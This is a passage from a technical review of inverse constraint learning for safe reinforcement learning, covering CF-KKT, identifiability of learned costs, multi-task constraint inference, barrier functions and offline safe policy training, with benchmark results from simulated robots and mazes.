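For the sequences it keeps, CF-KKT pushes the average learned cost $\hat c$ above a margin $m$:

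$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CF}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k \max\Big(m - \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} \hat c(x_h^{(k)},u_h^{(k)}),\; 0\Big)^2}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The weight $w_k$ is 1 if sequence $k$ has a positive advantage and 0 otherwise. The method permits a step when its cost is zero or less. The margin was 1 for simulated robots and 2 for mazes.

The lemma guarantees only that each sequence contains at least one violation, but the loss averages over steps and so gives all 24 equal weight. Zhang and colleagues defend this by checking the kept sequences against the true rules. In five simulated robot tasks, 75% to 100% of the predicted states were forbidden, and at least 92% of the sequences contained a violation.

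The share depends on how quickly an action can cause a violation. In HalfCheetah, the robot must not go too far back. None of the kept sequences broke this rule at the first step, but 83% did at the last, since altered actions take time to change the robot's position. The loss still raises the cost of those early steps.

These figures support the principle less than they appear to, because Zhang and colleagues do not report them for the rejected sequences. The noise added to the robots' actions had a standard deviation of 2, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the expert's action is 0, about 62% of the altered values end up at −1 or 1. Such extreme actions may often violate the constraints whether or not they earn more reward. Showing that a positive advantage identifies violations would require finding clearly more of them in the kept sequences than in the rejected ones.

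### Optimality conditions on expert steps

Pushing up the cost of imagined violations does not determine where the permitted region ends. CF-KKT gets this information from the expert's steps by using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the solution of a well-behaved optimisation problem with constraints. Leaving aside the laws of motion, they require a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ such that

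$$\nabla r = \lambda \nabla c, \qquad \lambda c = 0, \qquad c \le 0.$$

Suppose the reward rises with speed, and the expert drives at a steady 100 km/h. The reward's slope is still positive at that speed, so a constraint must be stopping the driver from going faster. The left equation therefore requires $\lambda > 0$, and the middle one then gives $c = 0$, which puts the limit at exactly 100. If another driver settles at 80 because the reward peaks there, the slope is zero and $\lambda$ can be zero too, so that driver provides no evidence of a limit. Unlike the lemma, these conditions require only local optimality.

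Exact conditions for a whole trajectory also include multipliers $\nu_t$ for the laws of motion, and each $\nu_t$ depends on the one for the next step. When Zhang and colleagues included these multipliers, training produced infinite or undefined losses on two robots and destroyed the reward on the others. They attribute this to the chain of multipliers. If each multiplier were 10% larger than the next, the multipliers would grow by a factor of more than $10^{41}$ going backward over 1,000 steps, which is too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

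They therefore treat each step separately, with bounded multipliers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KKT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\big\lVert \nabla\big(-r + \tilde\lambda\,\hat c + \tilde\nu\cdot\hat f\,\big)\big\rVert^2 + 10\max(\hat c,0)^2 + 0.01\,(\tilde\lambda\hat c)^2 + 0.1\,|\hat c|\Big].$$

The gradient is with respect to the state and action, with both multipliers held fixed. Its squared length measures how much of the reward gradient the constraint and dynamics terms do not cancel. The next term penalises a positive cost on expert steps. The term with weight 0.01 penalises a constraint that restricts the expert at points away from the constraint boundary, and the last term keeps expert costs from falling far below zero. The multiplier $\tilde\lambda = 100\,\sigma(\hat c)$ is 50 at the boundary and about 0.7 at $\hat c = -5$. Each component of $\tilde\nu$ stays between −100 and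 100.

Separating the steps makes training stable but loses the restriction that neighbouring steps place on $\nu_t$ in the exact conditions. Without that restriction, $\tilde\nu$ may account for some of the reward's influence that the constraint should account for.

Optimality is much more informative when the learner knows the form of the rule. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues left only one number in the rule unknown and solved for it with an integer program, using the full conditions, learned dynamics and a single expert trajectory. For HalfCheetah, the program estimated the limit on how far back the robot may go as −2.98, close to the true value of −3. For a quadcopter avoiding a sphere, it recovered the squared radius of 64 exactly.

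For Ant, it estimated the limit as −2.05, while the true limit is −3. The demonstrations also fitted the optimality conditions less well, as one would expect from a suboptimal expert. ICSDICE, which used the same form of rule and additional suboptimal trajectories, estimated −1.23 for HalfCheetah and −3.99 for Ant. The two errors for Ant are about the same size, but −2.05 is too strict, while −3.99 would let the robot enter the forbidden area.

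### What each half contributes

Zhang and colleagues trained the cost model with each loss alone and with both. They then applied it to a mixed dataset and measured the share of transitions that it permitted:

| Task | Truly permitted | Imagined violations only | Optimality conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, joint limit | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
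| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position limit | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

Training only on imagined violations produces a model that forbids everything, because no term in the loss lowers a cost. Training only on optimality conditions usually produces a model that permits too much. With both losses, the share was closest to the true value on average, though always too low.

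The results differed for the raw costs, which Zhang and colleagues compared by measuring how often a forbidden state had a higher cost than a permitted one (guessing would give 50%). Imagined violations alone averaged 78%, optimality conditions alone 56%, and both together 75%. Adding the optimality conditions worsened the ranking on three of the five tasks, including a drop from 90% to 62% on Ant's joint limit. The optimality conditions mainly help by putting the boundary between permitted and forbidden states in a usable place.

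A simpler loss that only requires expert costs to be near or below zero cannot replace them. Combined with the imagined violations, it permitted 1% to 15% of the transitions.

### Results against ICSDICE

The first comparison used four two-dimensional mazes with hidden obstacles. CF-KKT had about 30,000 expert transitions per maze, and ICSDICE had another 7,000 that might contain violations. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, on a scale from 0 to 1. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. The difference was largest in a maze with a round obstacle (0.815 against 0.428) and smallest in one with a wide obstacle (0.724 against 0.600).

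For every method, the predicted region was the 15% of grid points with the highest learned cost. The overlap therefore shows how well each method ranks points by danger, but it doesn't test the boundary the method would produce without the fixed 15% cutoff.

A planner then used the learned maps to find routes. With CF-KKT's maps, 4% to 9% of the steps were inside the true obstacles, compared with 14% to 21% with ICSDICE's. Even with the true map, the figure reached 6% in one maze because the controller following the route cut corners.

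The second comparison used the benchmark from the ICSDICE paper, in which simulated robots must obey a hidden rule. The table gives the average number of violating steps in a 1,000-step episode, over ten runs:

| Robot | Hidden rule | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed at most 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Combined turning speed of four joints at most 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot angle at most 0.3 either way | 110.6 | 17.6 |
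| HalfCheetah | Position no further back than −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed at most 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT had fewer violations on every task. Its return was higher on Hopper and on Ant with the joint limit, and lower on the other three tasks. Results varied widely between runs. On HalfCheetah, the difference between the methods was only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could be chance. The rules are meant to hold at every step, but Walker still broke its rule in 7% of steps.

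CF-KKT learned its cost model from 50,000 expert transitions, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 transitions from the mixed dataset. Both methods then trained their final policies on the mixed data, after using the learned constraint to filter out transitions classified as unsafe. Between 23% and 74% of the mixed transitions broke the rule, depending on the task. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can infer a constraint without recorded violations, but not that the whole process, including policy training, can work without them.

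### A known reward and an extrapolated model

CF-KKT requires the reward and its gradient, but many natural rewards have no useful gradient. For example, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else is flat almost everywhere, so the optimality conditions provide almost no information about the constraints.

Zhang and colleagues tested using a neural network to learn the reward from recorded values. Such a network can predict the reward accurately and still get its slopes wrong. Violations rose on all five tasks, including from 15 to 89 on Ant's joint limit and from 54 to 134 on HalfCheetah. Both of these results were worse than ICSDICE's with the recorded rewards.

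Also training the network to match the true slopes reduced violations on every task, to 67 and 51 on those two. But the true slopes come from the reward formula, so this version doesn't help someone who lacks the reward. The results suggest that the premise about the reward matters a great deal in practice, even when only the slopes are wrong.

The dynamics model has a related weakness, because it learns only from expert steps but is used to predict the effects of actions that the expert avoided. Careful drives contain no skids, so a model trained on them may predict time savings that no real car could achieve, and the cost model then learns a false rule. The dynamics model may also miss a real shortcut, which leaves the cost model with no imagined violation to learn from. Zhang and colleagues compared the predicted states with the true rules, but this cannot reveal either error because it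 doesn't check whether the actions would really lead to those states.

Zhang and colleagues prove a limited robustness result for rules of known form. Under certain regularity conditions, a small change in the model's parameters changes the recovered limit by a roughly proportional amount. The result does not cover large errors, which are most likely to occur far from the expert's behaviour.

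## What the demonstrations leave undetermined

Even a learner with a perfect model of the dynamics and unlimited demonstrations could not always work out the true cost, because different costs can explain the same behaviour. In the 5-by-5 grid, for example, three maps of the forbidden region still fitted after four demonstrations. Liu and colleagues write in their survey that many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same data, which is why most ICRL methods assume a known reward, but knowing the reward removes only part of the ambiguity.

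### The level of the cost

When trajectories have equal lengths, adding a constant $k$ to the cost of every step does not change a ranking loss. But it adds $kT$ to the total cost of a $T$-step trajectory, and a safety limit applies to that total. Suppose a lawful drive of 100 steps costs 0, an unsafe one of the same length costs 3, and the limit is 1. Setting $k = 0.05$ raises the totals to 5 and 8, so both drives exceed the limit, while $k = -0.05$ lowers them to −5 and −2, so both satisfy it. Something other than the ranking must fix the constant, such as a requirement that expert steps cost zero.

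Rankings also don't determine the sizes of the costs. Suppose one action always costs 5, while another costs 0 half the time and $x$ the other half. The three outcomes rank the same whether $x$ is 9 or 11, but the risky action has a lower expected cost than the safe one if $x = 9$ (4.5) and a higher one if $x = 11$ (5.5). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar gamble to prove that error-free comparisons may not determine the best policy. Comparisons with a known pattern of random error are more informative, because people disagree more often when the options are close in cost. A fixed label of "expert" or "unsafe" doesn't record how often people disagree.

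When trajectories differ in length, a constant error in the learned cost per step can make the agent prefer the wrong behavior. Suppose a crash costs 5 and ends the drive, and lawful steps cost nothing. If the learned cost is 0.1 too high at every step, a lawful drive of 100 steps costs 10, while crashing at the tenth step costs only 6. If it is 0.1 too low, the agent can lower its total cost by never arriving. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose dramatically in their experiments. They suggest it may partly explain why researchers often make every trajectory the same length.

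*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured both errors. When the learned reward was always positive (a negative cost), agents did not learn the task in any environment and continued each episode until time ran out. When it was always negative, episodes were shorter, but in a task with several endings the agents succeeded less often than with a reward that could take either sign. The common cost $-\log\phi$ is never negative, so it can also favour ending episodes early.

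A bias towards stopping early can look like skill when stopping early is the goal. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, therefore includes a pair of tasks that differ only in whether each step earns +1 or −1. An algorithm with this bias does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task.

### Which step gets the blame

Costs can also move between steps without changing the comparison of whole trajectories. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any function of the state, and define a new cost

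$$c'(s,a,s') = c(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This change is called *potential shaping*. In the total, the $\Phi$ term that one step adds cancels against the one that the next step subtracts, leaving

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c'_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c_t + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If all trajectories start in the same state and $\Phi$ is zero where they end, every total changes by the same amount. The individual steps can look very different, though. Let $\Phi$ be 1 when a car is close to a red light and too fast, and 0 otherwise, with no discounting:

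| Driver | Step | Original cost | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the light | Approaches too fast | 0 | 1 |
| | Crosses on red | 1 | 0 |
| Brakes late | Approaches too fast | 0 | 1 |
| | Brakes hard | 0 | −1 |

Both costs total 1 for the driver who runs the light and 0 for the driver who stops, so a limit on total cost gives the same result with either cost. But under the shaped cost, the driver who brakes late would violate a per-step limit of 0.5, while the actual crossing would not.

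Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Even infinitely many comparisons of complete trajectories, with Bradley–Terry errors, leave potential shaping undetermined. Comparisons of fragments of every length, down to single steps, remove this ambiguity, which is a theoretical reason to label short stretches of driving.

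People may not judge short stretches of behaviour by the cost incurred within them. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another in which a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Summing costs would rate the second clip as less safe because only it contains damage, but most people would probably disagree. Knox and colleagues instead model these judgements by *regret*, which measures how much worse the chosen actions are than the best available ones. Regret predicted their human volunteers' preferences better than summed reward did. In theory, unlimited rankings by regret also determine which policies are optimal.

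### States where failure is already unavoidable

Forbidding negative costs rules out the −1 for braking hard, but it doesn't determine when the cost is incurred. If no demonstration includes approaching too fast and then stopping, a cost of 1 for the approach and 0 for the crossing still fits the data.

Safe demonstrations cannot show which of two sets an expert is avoiding. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues compare the *failure set*, such as the position of a tree, with the *backward reachable tube*, which also includes every state from which hitting the tree is inevitable. They prove that the expert's best policies are the same whichever one the expert avoids. The tube contains the failure set, so a policy that avoids the tube never fails. A policy that never fails also avoids the tube, because it cannot enter a state from which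 failure is inevitable.

They then show that an ideal version of the inverse constraint loop learns the tube. At each state, its cost is the log ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's. If the expert's behaviour is random enough to reach every safe state sometimes, this ratio is infinite exactly where the expert can never go. Real experts are less varied, so Qadri and colleagues tested the prediction on about 200 navigation tasks around a circular obstacle, using one simulated car that could turn and change speed quickly and another that could not. For both cars, the learned region resembled the tube that a standard solver computed from the true obstacle, with some errors where there were few demonstrations.

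The tube depends on the vehicle, so a constraint learned from a light car is too lenient for a loaded lorry if a system only checks whether the present state is forbidden. The constraint can still keep the lorry safe after retraining with the lorry's own dynamics, because staying out of the forbidden region then requires braking earlier. A constraint learned from the lorry is needlessly strict for the car. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only what all of them forbid, but they have not tested this.

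### Places that nobody visited

A training loss depends only on the costs of the state-action pairs in the data, so changing the cost anywhere else leaves it the same. The form of the model decides what happens there. Suppose experts drive at 80 to 100 km/h and the unsafe drivers at 140 to 160. Three models can separate the two groups perfectly and still disagree about many other speeds:

| Cost model | 30 km/h | 130 km/h | 180 km/h |
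|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily with speed, limit halfway between the groups | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Separate cost for each speed, zero until the data raise it | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| High cost more than 20 km/h from any expert speed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

More data of the same kind would not help choose between these cost functions. The steadily rising cost looks best only because we already know that faster is more dangerous. Kim and colleagues built this sort of knowledge into their learner by restricting the cost to a linear function of a simulated robot's position, and it recovered a diagonal boundary from a single task.

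### Forbidding everything the expert did not do

The likelihood calculation for the two bridges already favoured forbidding everything the expert did not do. Kim and colleagues point out that the usual training loop also encourages this, because a learner rewarded for randomness occasionally visits every reachable state, including those the expert never visited. An agent that learned only from trips between home and work may therefore refuse to go to the shops.

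They treat learning a constraint as a game. In each round, a policy player maximises the known reward without exceeding the expert's own cost under the current constraint $c_i$. A constraint player then chooses the cost that best separates all the learners so far from the expert:

$$c_{i+1} = \arg\max_{c}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j\le i}\big(J(\pi_j,c) - J(\pi_E,c)\big) - R(c).$$

Here $J(\pi,c)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps, and $R$ is a strongly convex penalty. The objective sums the cost gap over every past learner, which also protects against constraint forgetting.

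Kim and colleagues prove that in at least one round, the best policy under the learned constraint earns at least as much reward as the expert and exceeds the expert's true cost by at most $\bar\epsilon T$. Here $\bar\epsilon$ is the constraint player's *average regret*, or how much better per round the best single constraint would have done in hindsight. It shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

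For the reward half of the proof, the expert always satisfies the limit, so the best permitted policy earns at least as much reward as the expert. For the safety half, each learner has a constraint value no higher than the expert's under the constraint of its own round. Low regret means that no fixed candidate constraint would have separated the learners from the expert by much more than the constraints chosen in each round did. Since the true constraint is among the candidates, the learners' average excess over the expert under it is at most $\bar\epsilon T$, and at least one learner does no worse than the average.

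This guarantee can hold even if the learned constraint differs from the true one. It covers only the demonstrated task, so the agent that refuses to go to the shops satisfies it.

### What several tasks add

The remedy is to demonstrate several tasks that share the same dynamics and constraint, so that one expert's demonstrations can cover states that another expert never visits. Each task then has its own policy player, with its own multiplier on the cost, and a single constraint player compares all the learners with all the experts.

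Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which the constraint carries over to new tasks. The stricter one is meant to identify the true cost and requires as many different experts as there are state-action pairs, or 400 for a world with 100 states and 4 actions. Each expert must be able to earn a higher reward if the constraint were removed, and no expert's occupancy distribution may be a mixture of the others'. They conclude in a lemma that the true cost is then the only one, up to scale, that gives all these experts the same expected cost.

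Even this is slightly too optimistic. Every occupancy distribution sums to 1, so a constant cost also gives all experts the same expected cost, and the true cost plus a constant passes the test. With discounting, the true cost plus a potential-shaping term passes too, because the term changes the total discounted cost of all policies with the same starting states by the same amount.

The other, weaker condition is that tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. With enough tasks, policies for new tasks are guaranteed to be nearly as safe and successful as the experts on average. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Because the guarantee is only about the average, the agent can still be very unsafe on a rare task. The guarantee also doesn't cover kinds of tasks outside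 the distribution.

In the ten-task maze, where learning from a single task had produced walls that did not exist, the policies matched the experts' reward and violations on all ten tasks after one round. The true walls appeared in the learned constraint only over later rounds, so the policies were safe on these tasks before the constraint was accurate.

### Labels for a barrier function

Yuxuan Yang and Hussein Sibai turn the timing ambiguity into an advantage in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. A *control barrier function* $B(x)$ is positive in states from which a system can stay safe and negative elsewhere, so it runs in the opposite direction to a cost. A safety filter uses it to adjust the commands of an ordinary controller as little as possible while ensuring that

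$$\dot B(x,u) + \alpha B(x) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes under the command $u$. With $\alpha = 1$, $B$ may fall by at most 0.2 per second when it stands at 0.2. The closer the system gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses.

Training $B$ requires states labelled safe or unsafe, and the unsafe set must include states from which failure is inevitable. Ideally, inverse constraint learning recovers exactly this set. Yang and Sibai learn a cost by comparing expert trajectories with those of a filtered controller. They then run the unfiltered controller, label each state it visits as unsafe if the state's cost exceeds a threshold, and train $B$ on the labels.

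The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision, with the share that reached the goal in brackets. ROCBF is an earlier method that treats states at the edge of the expert data as unsafe.

| Task | ROCBF | Learned labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, round obstacle | 0% (10%) | 0% (81%) | 0% (86%) |
| Inverted pendulum | 5% (95%) | 0.2% (99.8%) | 0.6% (99.4%) |
| Car, square obstacle | 69% (6%) | 1.8% (98%) | 0.3% (99.6%) |
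| Quadcopter near the ground | 75% (0%) | 17% (77%) | 1.5% (98%) |

Learned labels worked nearly as well as true ones except on the quadcopter. Part of the quadcopter's collision rate came from a shortcut that trains the barrier function only once, at the end. Without the shortcut, the collision rate fell to 9%.

The setting suits the method because the learner knew the dynamics and the experts were filtered versions of the learner's own controller, so nearly every difference between the two was due to safety. Results were very sensitive to the threshold, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the tasks. Yang and Sibai suggest choosing it by performance on validation data, but measuring safety there requires a way to recognise failures. For the point robot, the learned cost also marked open space far from the obstacle as unsafe, because the demonstrations stayed close to the obstacle.

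### Returning a set of constraints

If many constraints fit the demonstrations, a learner can return several of them. Zhao, Xu and colleagues call this Exploratory Inverse Constraint Learning (ExICL) in *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* (2025). A constraint belongs to their *feasible set* if the expert's policy is optimal under it.

Checking a candidate normally means training a new policy, which is too slow to do many times. Zhao and colleagues instead train one diffusion model on a fixed dataset of expert and other trajectories. The model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a plausible trajectory remains. To test a candidate cost $c$, they steer each step towards a higher $r - \lambda c$ and compare the result with the expert's trajectories. If the two match, they add $c$ to the set of constraints. Otherwise they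 lower $c$ on expert trajectories and raise it on the generated ones. After each addition, they continue the search with an extra term that favours costs that are sparse and differ from those already in the set.

On three mazes and three simulated robots, ExICL had violation costs between 0 and 0.01. In the maze with two walls, ICSDICE had a violation cost of 1.20 and behaviour cloning had 3.29. On HalfCheetah, ExICL earned a reward of 5,298 before any violation, compared with 2,315 for ICSDICE. On Ant, the two were level. At least for the mazes, these results come from only the sparsest constraint that ExICL found, so they don't measure the benefit of having many.

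Zhao and colleagues measure diversity by how much the constraints disagree about the cost of the same trajectory. These constraints disagreed more than those produced by adding random noise to a learned constraint or restarting training from random parameters. This measure is imperfect because a limit near zero forbids a trajectory whether its cost is 5 or 50. The robots also moved differently under different constraints, which is stronger evidence of diversity.

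Zhao and colleagues then leave the choice to the practitioner, who is supposed to use domain knowledge or the needs of the application, but they offer no procedure for making it. Obeying every constraint in the set would be cautious, but it could rule out every route to a new goal, because overly strict constraints also reproduce the expert's behavior. Choosing the sparsest constraint instead assumes that whatever the data do not show to be dangerous is allowed.

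### Demonstrators who are not optimal

Theory about sets of explanations is further along for rewards than for constraints. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the feasible set of rewards for an optimal expert, and also for one whose shortfall from the best possible return lies in a known range. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend this to several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal. Demonstrator $k$, with occupancy distribution $d_k$, comes with a declared bound $\epsilon_k$ on the shortfall. A reward $r$ stays in the set only if

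$$\max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{d}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{d_k}[r] \le \epsilon_k \quad\text{for every } k.$$

Each new demonstrator can shrink the set of candidate rewards but never enlarge it. The set can approach the rewards that explain an optimal expert even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. Suppose a driver falls 3 short of the best return under the true reward and 5 short under another candidate. An upper bound of 3 on the shortfall eliminates the other candidate, while a bound of 6 eliminates neither. An accurate bound on a poor driver's shortfall can therefore substitute for a good driver's demonstrations. But a bound of 2 is too low and would eliminate both candidates, including the true reward.

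A constant reward makes every demonstrator optimal, so adding demonstrators can't exclude it, and the method needs additional rules to do so. The theory also doesn't cover hard constraints.

Unsafe examples also shrink the set of feasible rewards. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which infers rewards from preferences about language-model outputs, proves that adding failure constraints always makes this set strictly smaller. But the original set is a cone, so it contains arbitrarily scaled-down copies of every reward in it. Requiring a positive margin on a failure removes these small copies even if larger copies of the same rewards all remain feasible, so a strictly smaller set may narrow down the reward very little.

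### Does the true constraint matter?

Kim and colleagues (2023) consider constraint recovery a distraction on realistic problems. Recovery requires knowing the cost everywhere, while an agent needs to know it only where it might go in pursuit of reward. When they repeated their single-task experiments with random noise in the experts' actions, the learner no longer recovered the exact constraint, but its policy earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

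*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that much research ignores ambiguity for a similar reason, because every reward that fits the data works equally well in the intended application. Skalse and colleagues confirm that most kinds of data are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where learning took place. One exception is comparisons without errors, which give only an order. Labels that put every unsafe trajectory above every expert one are close to this case, so we cannot rely on the general result for ranking methods.

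Recovering the true constraint matters when conditions change. Zhang and colleagues aim to do this and criticise ICRL for offering few guarantees that the learned constraint is accurate. Skalse and colleagues show how badly transfer can fail when a cost depends on the outcome of an action. Suppose hard braking on a dry road causes a skid one time in ten. A cost of 10 for each skid and a cost of 1 for each hard stop have the same average, so we cannot tell them apart from an expert's choices on that road. On an icy road where half of all hard stops end in a skid, the averages are 5 and 1. If the skid cost is the true one, training a policy with the other would understate the danger by a factor of five, even if the policy matched the expert perfectly on the dry road.

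## Training a safe policy on a learned cost without new data

A cost model's mistakes matter more once a policy is trained on it, because the policy shifts towards behaviour whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose a car is stuck behind a slow lorry, and the limit on expected cost is 1. Thousands of recorded drivers stayed behind the lorry, and none overtook it on the hard shoulder.

| Action | Recorded examples | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost |
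|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | Thousands | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overtake on the hard shoulder | None | 8 | 10 | 0.2 |

The predicted cost of staying behind is accurate because the recordings cover it, but the predicted cost of overtaking on the hard shoulder is pure extrapolation. Both predictions are well below the limit, so the policy overtakes, although the true cost is ten times the limit. In a simulator, the learner's own overtaking would become a new unsafe example and raise the predicted cost. Offline training never produces that example, so more training on the same data doesn't correct the prediction.

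Even if a cost model's errors average zero, a policy trained on it can favor actions whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose there are twenty unseen actions, each with a true cost of 5, and the prediction errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest prediction will be about 3.1 on average, so a policy that minimizes predicted cost will pick an action whose cost is underestimated by nearly 2.

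Errors also build up over time. Most offline methods use a cost critic, whose estimate for one state depends on its own estimate for the next. If each step adds an underestimate of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic underestimates the total discounted cost by $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$.

This happens even when the cost of every recorded step is known. Liu and colleagues tested several offline methods with the true costs in DSRL. One of them, BCQ-Lag, averaged 18 times the cost limit on HalfCheetah's speed task but only 0.17 times the limit on Walker2d's. CPQ reached 12.5 times the limit on a task with buttons and hazards, but had almost no cost and almost no reward on the driving tasks. They attribute these results to the critics, which can underestimate the cost and make the penalty negligible, or overestimate it and make the policy too cautious. Using a learned cost adds its own errors to those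 of the critic.

### Four ways to use what was learned

| Use | Errors it tolerates | Errors that make it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with an adjustable multiplier | A wrong scale, if the limit has the same scale | Low predictions for unseen actions |
| Removing suspect transitions | Wrong sizes, if each step stays on the correct side of the threshold | Unsafe steps that fall below the threshold |
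| Weighting or sorting whole trajectories | Errors on single steps that barely change the totals | Low totals for a whole class of unsafe trajectories |
| Staying within the support of safe data | Ignorance of how bad each violation is | Unsafe steps in the safe data, or too generous an estimate of the support |

**A penalty.** The policy maximises $r - \lambda \hat c$, where $\hat c$ is the learned cost, and training adjusts the multiplier by

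$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C(\pi) - b)\big).$$

Here $\hat C(\pi)$ is the critic's estimate of the policy's total cost, $b$ is the limit and $\eta$ is a step size. In the lorry example, the estimate never exceeds 0.2, so $\lambda$ falls to zero. A fixed multiplier would have to exceed 30 to prevent the overtaking, although 0.31 would be enough with the true costs. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced CPQ, notes that multiplier methods satisfy the constraint only in the limit of long training. In offline training, even then they are only sure to satisfy it for the estimated cost.

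One remedy is to make the cost estimates deliberately pessimistic. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains a critic to keep its average cost estimate for unsafe and unfamiliar actions at or above a chosen floor. But the floor has to be high enough. Raising the predicted cost of overtaking from 0.2 to 2 still lets the policy overtake 47% of the time, for an expected true cost of 4.8. A floor of 10 would solve the problem in this example, but it would also rule out harmless actions missing from the data.

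**Removing transitions.** A learner can discard every step whose cost exceeds a threshold and train on the rest, as CF-KKT does before its final policy training. How far a cost exceeds the threshold doesn't matter, so running a red light can have a cost of 5 or 50 as long as both are above it. Removing steps also doesn't push the policy toward unseen actions with low predicted costs, unless the later training maximises an estimated reward.

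Filtering violations out of the data does not teach the policy to avoid them. If the filter removes a car crossing on red but keeps its fast approach, the policy learns the approach and has no example of what to do at the light. The policy also loses examples of recoveries, such as hard braking, that the filter wrongly flags as violations.

SafeMIL gives more weight to imitating trajectories with a low total learned cost. This tolerates a misjudged step if the total stays about right, but the scale of the cost matters because the weights are exponential. Sorting trajectories into groups is less sensitive to scale, if the cutoff is in the right place.

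### TraC

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, use sorting in a method called TraC. They first divide the recorded trajectories by their true total cost. The safe trajectories with the highest rewards become "desirable", and all the unsafe ones become "undesirable", together with the safe ones that earned least. Training then turns the policy itself into a classifier. The score of a trajectory is

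$$\psi(\tau) = \alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a clone of the whole dataset and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The score is positive if the policy is more likely than the clone to take the recorded actions. The loss treats $\sigma(\psi)$ as the probability that the trajectory is desirable, so training raises the scores of desirable trajectories and lowers the others.

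Simply minimising the log-probability of unsafe actions would be unstable because log-probability has no lower bound. TraC's loss pushes the policy away from an undesirable trajectory with a strength proportional to $\sigma(\psi)$, so the push weakens once the policy has moved away, much as the ranking loss shrinks for pairs already in the right order.

A policy that moves away from a recorded action may move towards one that nobody recorded. This may be why policies trained on undesirable trajectories alone earned very little reward and sometimes had a very high cost. Pretraining the reference policy is also essential. When Gong and colleagues skipped it on eight tasks, the average return fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and the average cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71 times the limit.

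Gong and colleagues compared TraC with other methods on all 38 DSRL tasks, using true costs throughout. The table gives the average cost as a multiple of the limit, with the return in brackets:

| Method | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable multiplier (BCQ-Lag) | 3.29 (0.50) | 3.11 (0.74) | 2.05 (0.54) |
| Cloning only the safe trajectories | 0.75 (0.34) | 0.82 (0.52) | 0.58 (0.18) |
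| TraC | 0.92 (0.40) | 0.52 (0.61) | 0.55 (0.53) |

Even the plain filter was far safer than the multiplier, which suggests that much of the danger comes from using a critic to evaluate behaviour outside the data. TraC kept its cost within the limit on every Bullet Safety Gym and MetaDrive task, and on most of the other tasks.

### From true costs to inferred labels

These results assume a perfect cost. Seo and colleagues ran three methods twice, once with true information and once with labels inferred from demonstrations. To infer the labels, they trained one classifier to separate safe from unlabelled data and another to separate fast from unlabelled data, then gave each step a cost of 0 or 1 and a reward of 0 or 1.

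The methods were TraC; CDT, a sequence model that chooses actions to reach a target reward and cost; and FISOR-IL, which learns from the costs which actions are feasible and imitates within them. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 38, on which each met the limit:

| Method | Limit met, true information | Average return | Limit met, inferred labels | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
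| TraC | 30 | 0.42 | 29 | 0.23 |
| CDT | 20 | 0.58 | 20 | 0.38 |
| FISOR-IL | 35 | 0.35 | 4 | 0.59 |

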